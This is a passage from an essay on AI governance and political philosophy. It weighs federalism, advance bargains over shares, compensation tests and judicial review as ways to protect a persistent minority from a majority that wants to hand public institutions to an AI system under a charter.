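The most familiar version is federalism, which divides powers between a central government and regions. Canada's provinces, for example, run their own schools. Abizadeh thinks political equality may require federalism where minorities are persistent. Groups that live side by side can divide powers too. In Brussels, the French-speaking and Dutch-speaking communities run separate schools, and parents choose between them. With AI, each group could have a fixed share of the public computing power, or its own AI system under its own charter.

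Suppose A hands its own institutions to the AI system in the charter example, while B keeps its existing ones. Running two sets costs more, so each A member gains 7 instead of 10, and each B member loses 2 instead of 20. The total is:

60 × 7 − 40 × 2 = +340

Under the original charter it was −200. B could also adopt the system later by its own vote, if A's experience turned out well.

If the domains are territorial, the result depends on where people live. Suppose the society consists of two regions of 50 people, and each region decides for itself. If each has 30 A members and 20 B members, B loses in both. If instead one region has 38 B members and 12 A members, B wins there, and A wins in the other by 48 to 2. The number of people who lose falls from 40 to 14, but 12 of those 14 are A members, who may be a persistent minority where they live.

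### A bargain before anyone has won

Since A wins every common vote, it has no obvious reason to agree to a division. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse give a reason that applies while nobody knows who will hold power. The United States and China could agree that whichever develops superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that both should want this because a guaranteed 20 percent of all power and resources is worth more than a 20 percent chance of everything.

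Whether a guaranteed 20 percent share is better than a 20 percent chance of owning everything depends on how value grows with the size of the share. Let owning everything be worth 1. If value grows with the square root of the share, the guaranteed share is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while the chance of owning everything is worth 0.2. If value is proportional to the share, both are worth 0.2.

In the square-root case, a country with a 20 percent chance of winning would do as well with a sure 4 percent, because √0.04 is 0.2. A rival with an 80 percent chance would need at least 64 percent. So both gain from any deal that gives the weaker country between 4 and 36 percent. The range narrows as the likely winner becomes clearer:

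| Stronger side's chance of winning everything | Shares for the weaker side that benefit both |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 25 to 75 percent |
| 80 percent | 4 to 36 percent |
| 95 percent | About 0.3 to 10 percent |
| 100 percent | None |

If value is proportional to the share, a deal can benefit both sides only if the race itself could destroy something, whatever their odds of winning. Suppose racing has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that leaves nothing for anyone. The 80 percent favourite then expects 72 percent of the total and its rival 18 percent, so by agreeing not to race they would gain another 10 percent to divide. Aarne and Petrie likewise find that a country with an 80 percent chance of winning could still do better by joining a treaty, given plausible assumptions about the value of victory and the risk of disaster. They suggest that if it still hesitated, the weaker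 country could offer it better terms.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, make a similar argument about individuals. They think most people would much rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10 percent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none. This seems true, but the people competing to control AI may be unusual. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that some people might want galaxies as collector's items, or ever more shrines to themselves. Someone like that would gain little from a guaranteed share.

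A and B are in a worse position to make this bargain than two evenly matched countries, because A already knows it would win a vote on the charter. But A's members don't know who would control the AI system afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse think nearly everyone in a country might agree, early on, that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. B could probably persuade A to accept that limit more easily than to give B a share of its own, and B would benefit from the limit too.

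### Making the promise binding

Once one side has won, it no longer has a reason to share. In the square-root example, a winner that gives up the promised 20 percent gets an outcome worth 0.89, while one that breaks its promise gets 1. Both sides can foresee this when they negotiate, so the bargain is worth little unless something can hold the winner to it after it wins.

Ordinary treaties offer little help, because no outside authority can keep a country in an agreement it wants to leave. *Does the grand coalition form* (2026), a study of how coalitions form, contrasts countries with AI agents, whose agreements software can enforce. The software can hold an agent's collateral until the agent has done what it promised, keep the deposit of any agent that leaves early, or carry out the agreement automatically through a shared protocol. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect better technology to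 let rivals verify compliance without seeing each other's secrets.

These methods work only while the winner cannot seize the collateral or rewrite the protocol, and a country that controlled superintelligence might be able to do both. Handing over the shares before anyone has won would be safer. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, which would give each of them something the others need. B's equivalent would be to have its own computers, trained staff and budget before the charter vote.

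Even this may not last. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that people could make a lasting deal with AI systems far more powerful than themselves. Agreements generally survive when both parties benefit, and large imbalances of power between human groups have usually gone badly for the weaker group. The same warning applies to B if A's automated economy no longer needs B's workers, taxes or votes.

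### What a widely acceptable arrangement would include

Bostrom and colleagues look for features that people with very different politics would have more reason to want if superintelligence were coming. Three of these features concern who gets what, but Bostrom and colleagues don't propose a particular division.

Under one proposed principle, "universal benefit," everyone exposed to the risk from superintelligence should get some of the gains. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear her share of the danger, so fairness requires that she also share in the benefits if superintelligence goes well.

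Another is "epsilon-magnanimity", generosity that takes only a tiny fraction of total resources. It covers goals that few people oppose except because of the expense. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5 percent of world output could give everybody $40,000 a year if the economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its size when they wrote. At that level of wealth, whether the rich give anything at all matters much more than whether they give 1 percent or 10 percent.

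They also ask for "continuity", meaning enough stability for people to rely on agreements, and no unnecessary concentration or reshuffling of wealth and power.

These requirements would protect B's income better than its authority. A could pay every B member $40,000 a year and still run B's courts with an AI system that B rejects. Bostrom and colleagues want individuals to keep a decent degree of control over their own lives, perhaps through inalienable rights, but B also wants to run some institutions as a group. Separate domains could make this a request that epsilon-magnanimity covers, since human-run courts for B would take little from A.

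### Several model constitutions instead of one

A society that uses AI in public services could also approve several model constitutions at once. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a "People's AI Constitution Council" of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve two-year terms after three months of training. They would choose three constitutions from drafts submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would test models trained on each draft and could reconvene the Council if AI capabilities changed. Companies would have to adopt one of the three to qualify for federal contracts, but others could train their models however they liked.

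Three constitutions leave room for disagreement, but whether they help B depends on how the Council votes. A would almost always have a majority on a randomly chosen panel of 100, so it could fill all three places if each were decided by simple majority. If each member instead had a single vote and any draft with 26 votes won a place, B would have enough members to win one in more than 99 percent of panels.

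B's members would then need some way to use the constitution they had chosen. Frazier lets companies choose among the three constitutions, and every company might pick A's favourite. The government could make the scheme a real division by letting each region, school or patient choose which approved model to use. The two-year term is a clear advantage over the charter, because a later Council could keep, amend or replace all three.

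### Choices that cannot be divided

Separate domains fail most clearly when someone builds a dangerous system. If A builds it in A's territory and it escapes control, B suffers as much as A. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on a coalition of states because a single country that refused could endanger all the others.

Separate domains can increase such a danger. Suppose ten regions may each decide whether to build the system, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one builds it is about 89 percent. If building it instead required a majority vote of the ten regions, the chance would be less than 1 percent.

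A promised share of the benefits doesn't solve this. It may satisfy someone who thinks the risk is worth taking for the right reward, but it is worth nothing to someone who thinks the system would probably kill her. A federation would have to put the decision to build such systems to a common vote, with a special threshold or a group veto, and leave the use of safe systems to the regions.

Separate budgets can also leave shared goals without enough money. Suppose a research programme on AI safety costs 100 and is worth 60 to A and 50 to B. Neither would pay for it alone, although together they value it at 110. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* discusses a broader version of this problem, which involves things everybody is glad exist, no matter who paid for them. A division should therefore leave some money in a common fund.

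### Values that concern other people's domains

Some people's values concern only how they themselves live. Other people want nobody to mistreat animals or create AI systems that might suffer, and dividing resources or jurisdictions doesn't satisfy them. If B believes that A's factory farms are an atrocity, B will still object to them after getting farms of its own.

The Kansas–Nebraska Act of 1854 let settlers in new American territories decide whether to allow slavery. Armed supporters of both sides moved into Kansas to sway the result, partly because neither side thought slavery was only the settlers' business. The law also gave no say to the enslaved people, who had the most at stake.

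Forethought's discussion of moral trade suggests that division can work when two views are "resource-compatible", meaning that the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom might happily build a society whose members have both. Two people who want to worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. In the charter example, compatibility is plausible if B cares about its own courts and schools, but much less so if B objects to anyone living under an AI government.

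Owning a domain also lets a group make threats. If one side cares about animals, a side that doesn't can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless it gets more resources. Forethought warns that carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the value of a divided future. A division would therefore need some rules that apply in every domain, such as a ban on torture. But if A's majority writes those rules, it can use them to take back B's authority one subject at a time.

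### Minorities inside a domain, and the right to leave

Every border creates new minorities, such as the 12 A members in B's region. Switzerland dealt with this by letting successively smaller areas vote. In 1974, voters in the French-speaking Jura region narrowly chose to leave the mostly German-speaking canton of Bern. Three southern districts had voted against leaving, so they held their own vote the following year and stayed. Municipalities along the new border could then choose a side. The town of Moutier kept disputing the result and joined the new canton of Jura only in 2026.

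The Swiss method works for people who live near others who agree with them. Someone who is alone in her views needs to be able to leave, which requires somewhere that will admit her, enough money to start again and knowledge of the alternatives. A member of B who leaves may lose everything if B holds its 40 percent as a group, but she can take her share with her if each person owns 1 percent. If ten members leave with their shares, though, the 30 who remain have to run the same schools and courts with a quarter fewer resources, so B's leaders have a reason to make leaving difficult.

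A domain's own AI system could make it much easier for its leaders to control what members read and what children learn to want. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay about dividing the universe between different kinds of values, proposes deliberately blocking information about some domains from reaching others. This is partly meant to preserve each domain's character, but people can't ask to move to a place they have never heard of. A better rule would guarantee everyone outside information, a share of resources they can take with them, and a periodic chance to leave without their leaders' permission.

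### How to fix the shares

Population is the simplest basis, and it gives B 40 percent. But populations change, and Bostrom and colleagues warn that digital minds with votes could copy themselves to gain influence. They describe one solution, which is to divide a voter's rights between her and any new beings she creates, so that each family line keeps the same weight. The same rule for shares would remove the incentive to make copies, but it would also penalise ordinary population growth. If B's population doubled while A's stayed the same, and B's share remained 40 percent, each B member would have half as much as each A member.

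Bargaining gives a different answer. The economist John Nash's solution, which *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) applies to relations between people and AI, maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no agreement. The theory does not require the no-agreement outcome to be what the parties had before they met. If A would pass the charter when talks failed, B would be bargaining from a loss of 20 per member and might accept very little. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* says that such bargains depend on power, whatever people believe about an equal say, and that well-informed rivals should settle near each side's odds of winning. B has almost no chance of winning a vote, so it needs either a share based on a principle or a bargain made before the outcome is certain.

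Shares could also follow investment. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* would allocate votes by equity, with 52 percent for the United States. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding countries. Other countries in good standing would also receive equity. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* suggests that a company could sell some shares with one vote each and others with 1,000, although it says that both profits and votes should ideally be spread widely. B should therefore ask whether its share gives it authority or only income.

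A division could instead follow what each group wants most. *Stratified Utopia* describes a future in which Earth and its surroundings go to ordinary human concerns, such as families and holy places, and distant galaxies go to values that can always use more resources. Each side could get about 99 percent of what it wants, even though the second would have nearly all the stars. The essay gives this outcome only about a 5 percent chance and concedes that people with ordinary values might come to want distant resources after more reflection.

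### A permanent division is also a lock-in

*Stratified Utopia* argues for dividing space rather than time, because an era reserved for ordinary human life would end when someone came to take the Earth. A division of space has no such deadline, but it also gives later generations no set date to renegotiate.

Any list of groups that hold shares will become outdated. Suppose each year 1 percent of the people who still identify with A or B, including descendants of the original members, stop doing so. After 50 years, about 40 percent of the population would belong to neither group, yet A and B would still hold all the shares. *Convergence and Compromise* adds that a bargain made today could give people all they want of things they soon tire of, but leave out what they would want once they were extremely rich.

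*What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for* argues for "viatopia", a society that keeps the resources and flexibility to choose its direction later instead of settling on an ideal now. But viatopia would also need structures that nobody could easily overturn. These two requirements conflict sharply for B, whose share isn't guaranteed if a majority can reopen the division. Yet a division that nobody can reopen is another kind of charter.

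A designer could guarantee each person an equal share that no vote could remove, while making the list of groups, their territories and their powers expire every 20 years. If the groups failed to agree on new terms, people would take their shares and form new groups, so A couldn't gain full control by refusing to negotiate. This would work better for money and computing power than for land or courts, which people can't easily take with them.

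People should also be able to lend their shares but not sell them permanently, because a poor generation might otherwise sell its descendants' independence. Bostrom and colleagues also worry that a sufficiently persuasive AI system could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. They suggest counting consent as valid only if the person had her own qualified AI adviser. Under that rule, B's members would need such advisers even to lend their shares.

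## Paying minorities for permanent losses

If B has no guaranteed share when the charter comes to a vote, A could still offer to pay for what B loses. Around 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed that a change is an improvement if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off. The test seemed to avoid comparing one person's welfare with another's, because each loser would judge for herself how much money would make up for her loss.

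### Payments that could happen and payments that do

The test doesn't require the winners to pay the losers. Kaldor's example was free trade, which reduced landlords' incomes, and he called it "a political question" whether the landlords should receive anything. Econlib's *When Is a Change a Good Thing?* gives the example of a dam that supplies power to a region's towns but floods the farmers' fields, leaving them only hillside sheep runs. Even if the farmers get nothing, the dam passes the test as long as the townspeople could pay them more than they lost, cover the cost of the dam and have something left over.

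Amartya Sen asked, "Even if the gainers could overcompensate the losers, why is that an improvement?" *Harming Irreparably*, by the economist George DeMartino, quotes this objection and adds that the test of whether winners could compensate losers is unnecessary when they actually pay in full. Some people then gain and nobody loses, and hardly anyone needs a special principle to approve of that.

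The charter fails even the weaker version of the test, because A's total gain of 600 cannot cover B's loss of 800.

| Loss to each B member | B's total loss | Payment needed from each A member | What each A member has left from a gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 800 | 13.3 | −3.3 |
| 15 | 600 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 480 | 8 | 2 |

With a loss of 12, the charter passes the test whether or not A pays. If A pays nothing, each B member is 12 worse off. If each A member pays 8, B's members break even. If each pays 10, every B member receives 15 and is 3 better off, while A's members break even. Any payment from 8 to 10 leaves no one worse off.

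A has little reason to pay voluntarily, since its 60 votes are enough to pass the charter. Even under a two-thirds rule, it would need to pay only the seven B members whose votes it bought. So the procedure would have to make payment to every loser a condition of adopting the charter.

DeMartino thinks the best defence of leaving losses uncompensated is that, although each change harms someone, everyone gains more than they lose over a lifetime of changes, so people would agree to the practice in advance. He points out that this works only if no loss is large enough to ruin anyone and losses fall more or less at random. Suppose each of ten changes gives 60 people 10 and takes 12 from the other 40. If chance decides who loses each time, each person can expect to gain 12 overall. If the same 40 people lose every time, each of them loses 120. The defence therefore fails for a persistent minority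 and for anyone who suffers a permanent loss that later gains cannot offset.

### Eight people with no price

Suppose the charter costs each B member 12, except that eight of them say no sum would make up for living under it. The reasoning behind the payment goes like this:

1. For each B member, there is a sum that would leave her as well off under the charter as without it.
2. Adding these sums gives B's total loss.
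3. A's total gain is larger than B's total loss.
4. So A can pay every B member enough and still be better off.

The eight deny step 1, and without it there are no amounts to add up in step 2. Denying step 1 is different from having a high price. After paying the other 32 members 12 each, A has 216 left, or 27 for each of the eight. If they wanted 30 each, step 3 would fail, but A could pay them if its gain grew enough. If they have no price, A cannot compensate them however much it gains.

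A can't solve this simply by giving 12 to each of the eight. The legal scholar Gary Lawson, quoted in Organizations and Markets' *Department of “Duh”* (2010), notes that the test requires that nobody lose "by her own standards".

Economists usually exclude people like the eight by assumption. According to DeMartino, the standard theory assumes that enough of one good can always make up for a loss of another. Someone who gives human judges absolute priority breaks this assumption, because she ranks any future without them below any future with them, no matter how rich she would be without them. DeMartino thinks people have projects and commitments that they value for more than the welfare they bring. Hicks himself eventually abandoned the idea that welfare is all that matters, as Suzumura recounts in *Pigou's "Old" Welfare Economics, Hicks's Farewell to Welfarism*.

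### Whether a refusal is a bluff

A's members might reasonably suspect the eight of holding out for more money. If the charter required everyone's agreement, eight people whose real price was 12 could claim that no amount would be enough and then settle for 27. Some psychologists think that many supposedly absolute values are "pseudosacred", meaning that people abandon them when keeping them would require too great a sacrifice.

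Some evidence on such payments comes from nuclear waste, which was also central to the German debate about irreversible decisions. In *The Cost of Price Incentives*, Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997) examined the claim that paying people can undermine their sense of civic duty, which Richard Titmuss had illustrated with blood donation. In the early 1990s, they asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a waste repository in their community, with and without compensation. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), acceptance fell from 50.8 to 24.6 percent when money was offered in a survey of 305 residents, and from 41.0 to 27.4 percent in another survey of 206. The size of the offer made no difference.

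Many residents may have been willing to help their country but not to sell their safety. The offer may also have made the repository sound more dangerous. The residents were also only answering a question, and might have behaved differently if somebody had actually paid them. But in a later randomised choice experiment, *Nuclear waste in my backyard* (Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues, 2022) found that some people wanted the benefits of nuclear energy without accepting the waste, and that economic incentives reduced this behaviour. So offering money can backfire, but it doesn't always, even for nuclear waste.

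*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) provides the best evidence about values that people refuse to trade. The researchers surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals. All opposed the compromises, but some also said that no benefit to their people could justify them. These "moral absolutists" made up 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and more than 80 percent of the refugees.

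Each participant saw one of three versions of a deal, chosen at random. In one version shown to settlers, Israel gave up 99 percent of the West Bank. Another added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. In the third, instead of the money, the Palestinians gave up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them.

Adding money or another material benefit reduced anger and support for violence among non-absolutists but increased both among absolutists. In that second group, the symbolic concession roughly halved the odds that a student would report intense anger and disgust, and it cut the odds that a settler would strongly support a violent response by about three-quarters.

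Participants in the study could have been bluffing, since nobody turned down real money and anger can be faked. But a bluffer would have little reason to soften in response to a concession that brought her no material benefit. Atran, in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), reports similar results from Indonesia, India, Afghanistan and Iran, including on issues that were not originally religious, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability. Opposition to rule by AI could become sacred in the same way. These later results come from the same research team, so independent replications would be more convincing.

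The Sioux of the northern United States have refused real money for land they lost. An 1868 treaty reserved the Black Hills for them and required three-quarters of the adult men to approve any sale. Congress took the hills in 1877 with signatures from only about 10 percent. In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million, but the tribes have left it in a government account, where it has grown to well over $1 billion. They want the land, although some members would like to take the money. The tribes have held out for over 40 years while living in some of the country's poorest communities, so the refusal is probably not a bluff to get a higher price, though it may be a way of bargaining for the hills.

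### Concessions instead of money

The third version of the settlers' deal suggests A might do better to offer B something other than money. Earlier laboratory studies also found that people will sometimes trade one sacred value for another. DeMartino suggests that when someone refuses money but accepts something else, she may be accepting acknowledgement of a wrong, such as an apology, rather than compensation.

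*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes exchanges that are possible because people's moral views differ. In Ord's example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul cares most about global poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty, and both think the world is better for it.

A trade like this could even make both groups better off under the original charter, which by itself makes each B member lose 20. Suppose a ban on factory farming would make each A member lose 3 and each B member gain 22. If A adopts the ban along with the charter, each A member gains 7 and each B member gains 2. Money could not do this, because every unit B receives costs A a unit, and A doesn't have enough. The ban works because B values it much more than A dislikes it.

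B also needs something to trade. Ord's most familiar examples are independent senators and small parties that hold the balance of power and support several government bills in return for the one policy they care about most. But a bloc of 60 doesn't need B's 40 votes unless the rules require B's consent.

The concession must also last as long as the charter. Ord notes that people who swap votes need to trust each other only until both have voted. This is true when both results are equally durable. If A can repeal the ban with 51 votes but nobody can repeal the charter, A can take back its concession the following year.

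Ord identifies another difficulty, counterfactual trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul would not have become vegetarian anyway. If A's younger members were already turning against factory farming, B would be accepting the charter in return for something it would soon have got without the deal.

### Losses to people not yet born

The loss of 12 includes only the 40 people who belong to B today. Their descendants will also live under the charter, and A has to price their losses before it can know who they are or what they will want.

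Suppose the charter costs B as a group 40 a year forever. A could set up a fund that pays out 40 a year, but the amount it needs depends on what the fund earns after inflation:

| Yearly return | Fund needed to pay 40 a year forever |
|---|---|
| 4 percent | 1,000 |
| 2 percent | 2,000 |
| 1 percent | 4,000 |

A would have to pay this money at the start, before most of its own gains arrived, so it has a reason to assume a high return. If it puts in 1,000 and the fund earns 1 percent instead of 4, B's descendants get 10 a year instead of 40. If B's population doubles, the same payment has to cover twice as many people.

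A later generation may also include people who would accept no payment for the loss, and nobody can ask them in advance. Adjusting the payments to the losses that later members report would not be reliable either. DeMartino cites the social theorist Jon Elster's point that oppressed people may stop wanting what they cannot have, to make their situation easier to bear. B's grandchildren might report no loss because the AI system ran the schools that taught them what to value.

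*Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues, 1990) reports a survey of 1,001 Nevadans about a proposed repository at Yucca Mountain. Their willingness to accept it depended especially on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was, and on whether they trusted the Department of Energy to manage the site safely.

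### Promises that outlast the need for consent

If A needs B's consent to pass the charter, it has a reason to promise generous payments. Once the charter is in force, A no longer needs B's consent and has a reason to stop paying.

Suppose A promises each B member 1.2 a year forever, starting immediately. With the discount factor of 0.9 from the loser's calculation, the promise is worth 12, which exactly covers her loss. But if she believes there is a 10 percent chance each year that A will stop paying for good, the promise is worth only about 6.3 to her, and A would have to promise nearly 2.3 a year to cover her loss. If A really meant to keep paying, the present value of those payments would be about 15 per A member, more than the 10 that each gains. So B's reasonable distrust can prevent a deal even when A is honest.

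Ord suggests several ways to deal with such distrust in ordinary moral trades, but they work badly here. Victoria can check on Paul and end their arrangement if he goes back to eating meat. B would notice if the payments stopped but couldn't end the charter. Repeated dealing encourages people to keep their word if they expect enough further rounds, but the charter leaves few. The two sides could also leave money with a third party, but this protects B only while A cannot seize the money.

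Paying B in full before the charter takes effect would be safer, as with resource shares agreed in advance, but A could still recover the money by taxing B more heavily afterwards. The charter could also be written to lapse automatically if A missed a payment. That would protect B well, but only if people could still shut the system down and run the institutions themselves, in which case they could probably make the whole charter reversible instead.

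### Payment without consent

Even a reliable payment doesn't give B's members back their say. A member who loses 12 and receives 15 is better off by her own estimate on the day she is paid, but if the AI system closes her children's school ten years later, she can't vote to reopen it. DeMartino lists the loss of political efficacy as a separate harm from the loss of income. Some people would exchange their say for enough money, and they have no complaint if they do so freely, but they can't make that exchange on behalf of their children.

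Compensation and consent can each occur without the other. Governments take land for roads and pay the owner the market price even if she refuses to sell. Half the residents in the larger Swiss survey were willing to accept nuclear waste without payment. Forced sale may be tolerable for a road, partly because the owner can still vote against the government that took her land. The charter would take away that vote, so payment under it is a much weaker substitute for consent.

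A designer therefore has to check whether the payment is enough, by each loser's own estimate of her loss, and whether B agrees. A ballot of B's members on the charter and the payments together could show whether B agrees. It would be more informative if A first paid a modest sum that B's members could keep whatever the result, because someone who can't pay her rent may accept 12 for something she would otherwise refuse to sell for 100.

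If 32 B members voted yes and eight voted no, B would have consented as a group, but the eight would not have. The simplest solution would be to let the eight keep human-run courts and schools, which would impose little on the other 92 people. If the system had to cover everybody, the designer would have to decide whether 92 people may permanently bind the other eight, a question no payment could settle.

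## Courts and entrenched rights

If the constitution guaranteed everyone a hearing before a human judge, the eight B members who would accept no payment for the charter could ask a court to stop it, even if the other 92 people had voted for it. Many countries give courts the power to set aside laws that violate constitutional rights, called judicial review. The eight members could use it without any votes from group A, but it lets a few unelected judges overrule the majority.

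### Why minorities might need judges

A leading American argument for judicial review began with *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), in which the US Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on shipping skimmed milk with added vegetable fat and left most economic regulation to legislatures. In the fourth footnote, Justice Harlan Fiske Stone suggested an exception for some laws, which judges might have to examine more strictly because "prejudice against discrete and insular minorities" might disable the political processes that usually protect minorities.

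The legal scholar John Hart Ely built a theory on this footnote in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He thought judges should act like referees, who enforce the rules and don't care which team wins. In his view, they should strike down laws that stop voters from replacing the people in power, and laws that burden a minority because the majority is hostile to it. A judge who followed Ely could block the charter without judging whether AI governs well, because the charter takes away later votes. B would have a weaker case against an ordinary law that A passed in good faith.

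The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin went further in *Freedom's Law* (1996), arguing that a majority has no authority over people it doesn't treat with equal concern and respect. If a gang of terrorists votes on what to do with a hostage, the decision doesn't bind him, even if they give him a vote. Dworkin concluded that democracy loses nothing when judges correctly strike down a law that denies people equal respect. He admitted that judges can be wrong, but said their mistakes damage democracy no more than a legislature's do.

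### Waldron's case against judicial review

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, argues that legislatures should have the last word on rights in a society that meets four conditions:

- Its democratic institutions work reasonably well, and its members keep checking whether they treat citizens as equals.
- Its courts also work reasonably well, and its judges are mostly unelected.
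- Most citizens and officials are committed to individual and minority rights.
- They nevertheless disagree, in good faith, about what those rights are.

Waldron sees no reason to expect judges to make better decisions than legislators in such a society. Britain's parliament debated abortion, homosexuality and the death penalty seriously in the 1960s and passed liberal laws on all three. American judges struck down about 170 labour laws between 1880 and 1935. Judges must also spend much of their effort on precedents and the wording of old texts, which can distract them from the moral question.

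His other argument concerns fairness. A citizen who disagrees with a decision may ask why those people made it and why they didn't give her side more weight. A legislature can answer that she had an equal vote in choosing its members, who then voted as equals on behalf of people like her. The US Supreme Court has no comparable answer. Its nine justices also decide by majority, sometimes 5 to 4, but they represent nobody, so the usual case for equal votes doesn't apply to them.

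Waldron doesn't accept that this exposes minorities to tyranny whenever they lose. He separates the people who lose a vote from the people whose rights the vote concerns. The two groups often differ. For example, many American men support abortion rights and many women oppose them. He worries about cases where the groups coincide, as when white legislators outvote black legislators in favor of white privilege.

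Waldron therefore treats Stone's discrete and insular minorities as a case that may fall outside his argument. An insular group, on his account, shares too few interests with other people to form coalitions. This describes B well, but not American Bolsheviks, whom he mentions as a group that always loses without deserving special protection. People who oppose a handover but have nothing else in common probably wouldn't count as insular either.

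Even for groups like B, Waldron thinks courts help only if judges are more sympathetic to the group than the majority is. Defenders of judicial review usually assume that any sympathy for a minority will be strongest among the elite, where judges come from. Waldron calls this an old prejudice against democracy. The Supreme Court's rulings against racial segregation in the 1950s were important, but he points out that ending segregation took strong legislation by Congress.

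Waldron's argument concerns ordinary legislation. The charter would undermine the argument's first condition, because citizens could no longer review and reform their institutions. A court that blocked the charter would protect the democratic process that Waldron wants to have the last word.

Waldron also concedes to Dworkin that passengers in an overcrowded lifeboat shouldn't vote on who has to leave, though he thinks they could vote between general rules, such as drawing straws or sending the oldest. This concession helps B because the charter, like the rule of sending the oldest, is a general rule whose losers everyone can identify before the vote.

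Courts could help prevent permanent mistakes even if judges were no wiser than legislators. Suppose each body judges a charter wrongly 30 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. A legislature alone would pass 30 percent of harmful charters and 70 percent of harmless ones. Requiring a court's approval as well would lower both figures by 21 points, to 9 and 49 percent. If harmful and harmless charters are equally common, the court is worthwhile as long as passing a harmful one is worse than blocking a harmless one. That seems likely, because a society can propose a blocked charter again but can't repeal one it has passed. But if the judges share the legislators' prejudices, their errors won't be independent and the benefit may disappear.

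The legal scholar Rosalind Dixon defends weak judicial review in most democracies and a stronger form where democracy works badly. Britain has a weak form, in which judges can declare that a law violates human rights but parliament decides whether to change it. Weak review would give B a public hearing and a reasoned judgment, but A could still pass the charter. A designer could reasonably use weak review for reversible AI decisions and strong review for permanent ones.

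### The German climate order

In March 2021, Germany's highest court applied constitutional rights to burdens that a law shifted into the future. The law, passed in December 2019, required the country to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, but set no limits for later years. The complainants, some of them very young, said the law did too little.

Most of their arguments failed. The state has a duty to protect life and health from climate change, and the headnotes to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) add that this can include an objective duty to protect future generations. But legislators have a lot of freedom in how they fulfil the duty, and the judges couldn't find that they had violated it.

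The successful argument concerned the complainants' own freedom, as explained in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021). It runs roughly as follows:

1. The constitution requires Germany to reach climate neutrality, and parliament has accepted the Paris Agreement's temperature target.
2. The target leaves a limited budget of carbon dioxide that the country can still emit.
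3. Carbon dioxide mostly stays in the atmosphere, so emissions allowed today irreversibly reduce what people can emit later.
4. Almost everything people do still causes emissions, so a sudden cut after 2030 would restrict nearly every kind of freedom.
5. The law therefore already affects the complainants' future freedom, and parliament must spread the burden fairly over time.

Under a fixed emissions budget, the more a country emits now, the less time it has to cut emissions later. If a country with a hypothetical budget of 100 units emits 9 a year for ten years, it has 10 left and must cut its emissions steadily to zero in about 2.2 years. If it emits 7 a year, it has 30 left and about 8.6 years to reach zero. The legal scholar Rike Krämer-Hoppe notes in *The Climate Protection Order of the Federal Constitutional Court of Germany* that the emissions allowed until 2030 would nearly exhaust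 Germany's real budget.

The court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to specify how emissions would fall after 2030, but it set no new target and left most of the choices to elected politicians. In June 2021, parliament went further and raised the 2030 target to 65 percent. Verfassungsblog's *Intertemporal Freedom in the Historic Climate Protection Ruling* (2023) ranks the order among the court's landmark decisions and describes it as recognizing a right to a proportionate distribution of freedom over time.

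### What a claim about AI would have to show

B wouldn't need this reasoning to challenge the charter, because the charter would take away B's political rights directly. The German order is more useful against laws that are formally reversible but use up something that later voters will need. The table compares the climate law with a government decision to automate tax assessment without training replacement staff, and with a licence to publish the weights of a dangerous model.

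| Element of the claim | Climate law | Automated tax assessment | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law uses up | The carbon budget | People who can do the work | The chance to control copies |
| Why people can't reverse this | Carbon dioxide stays in the air | Retraining may take longer than a government can wait | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Later loss of freedom | Sudden limits on emissions | Voters can't change who assesses taxes | Police may have to search private computers |
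| Constitutional duty behind the claim | Climate neutrality | Perhaps democratic control of the state | Perhaps protection of life |

The last row shows the main difficulty. The German judges stressed that the effect on future freedom arose in law as well as in fact, because the constitution would force later governments to cut emissions. Few constitutions contain anything comparable about AI. A claimant would have to derive a duty from general principles, such as democracy, and show that today's law would leave the state unable to fulfil it. Someone relying only on the duty to protect life could fail, as the climate complainants did on that argument, since parliament could say it had chosen a different way of managing the risk.

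The tax case looks most promising, because a claimant could measure how quickly trained staff were leaving. A court could follow the German example and require parliament to say how many people it will train and when it will review that number, without forbidding the AI system. People who want faster AI development could try a similar argument against a long ban, if they could show that it would deprive them of treatments within their lifetimes.

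### The limits of courts

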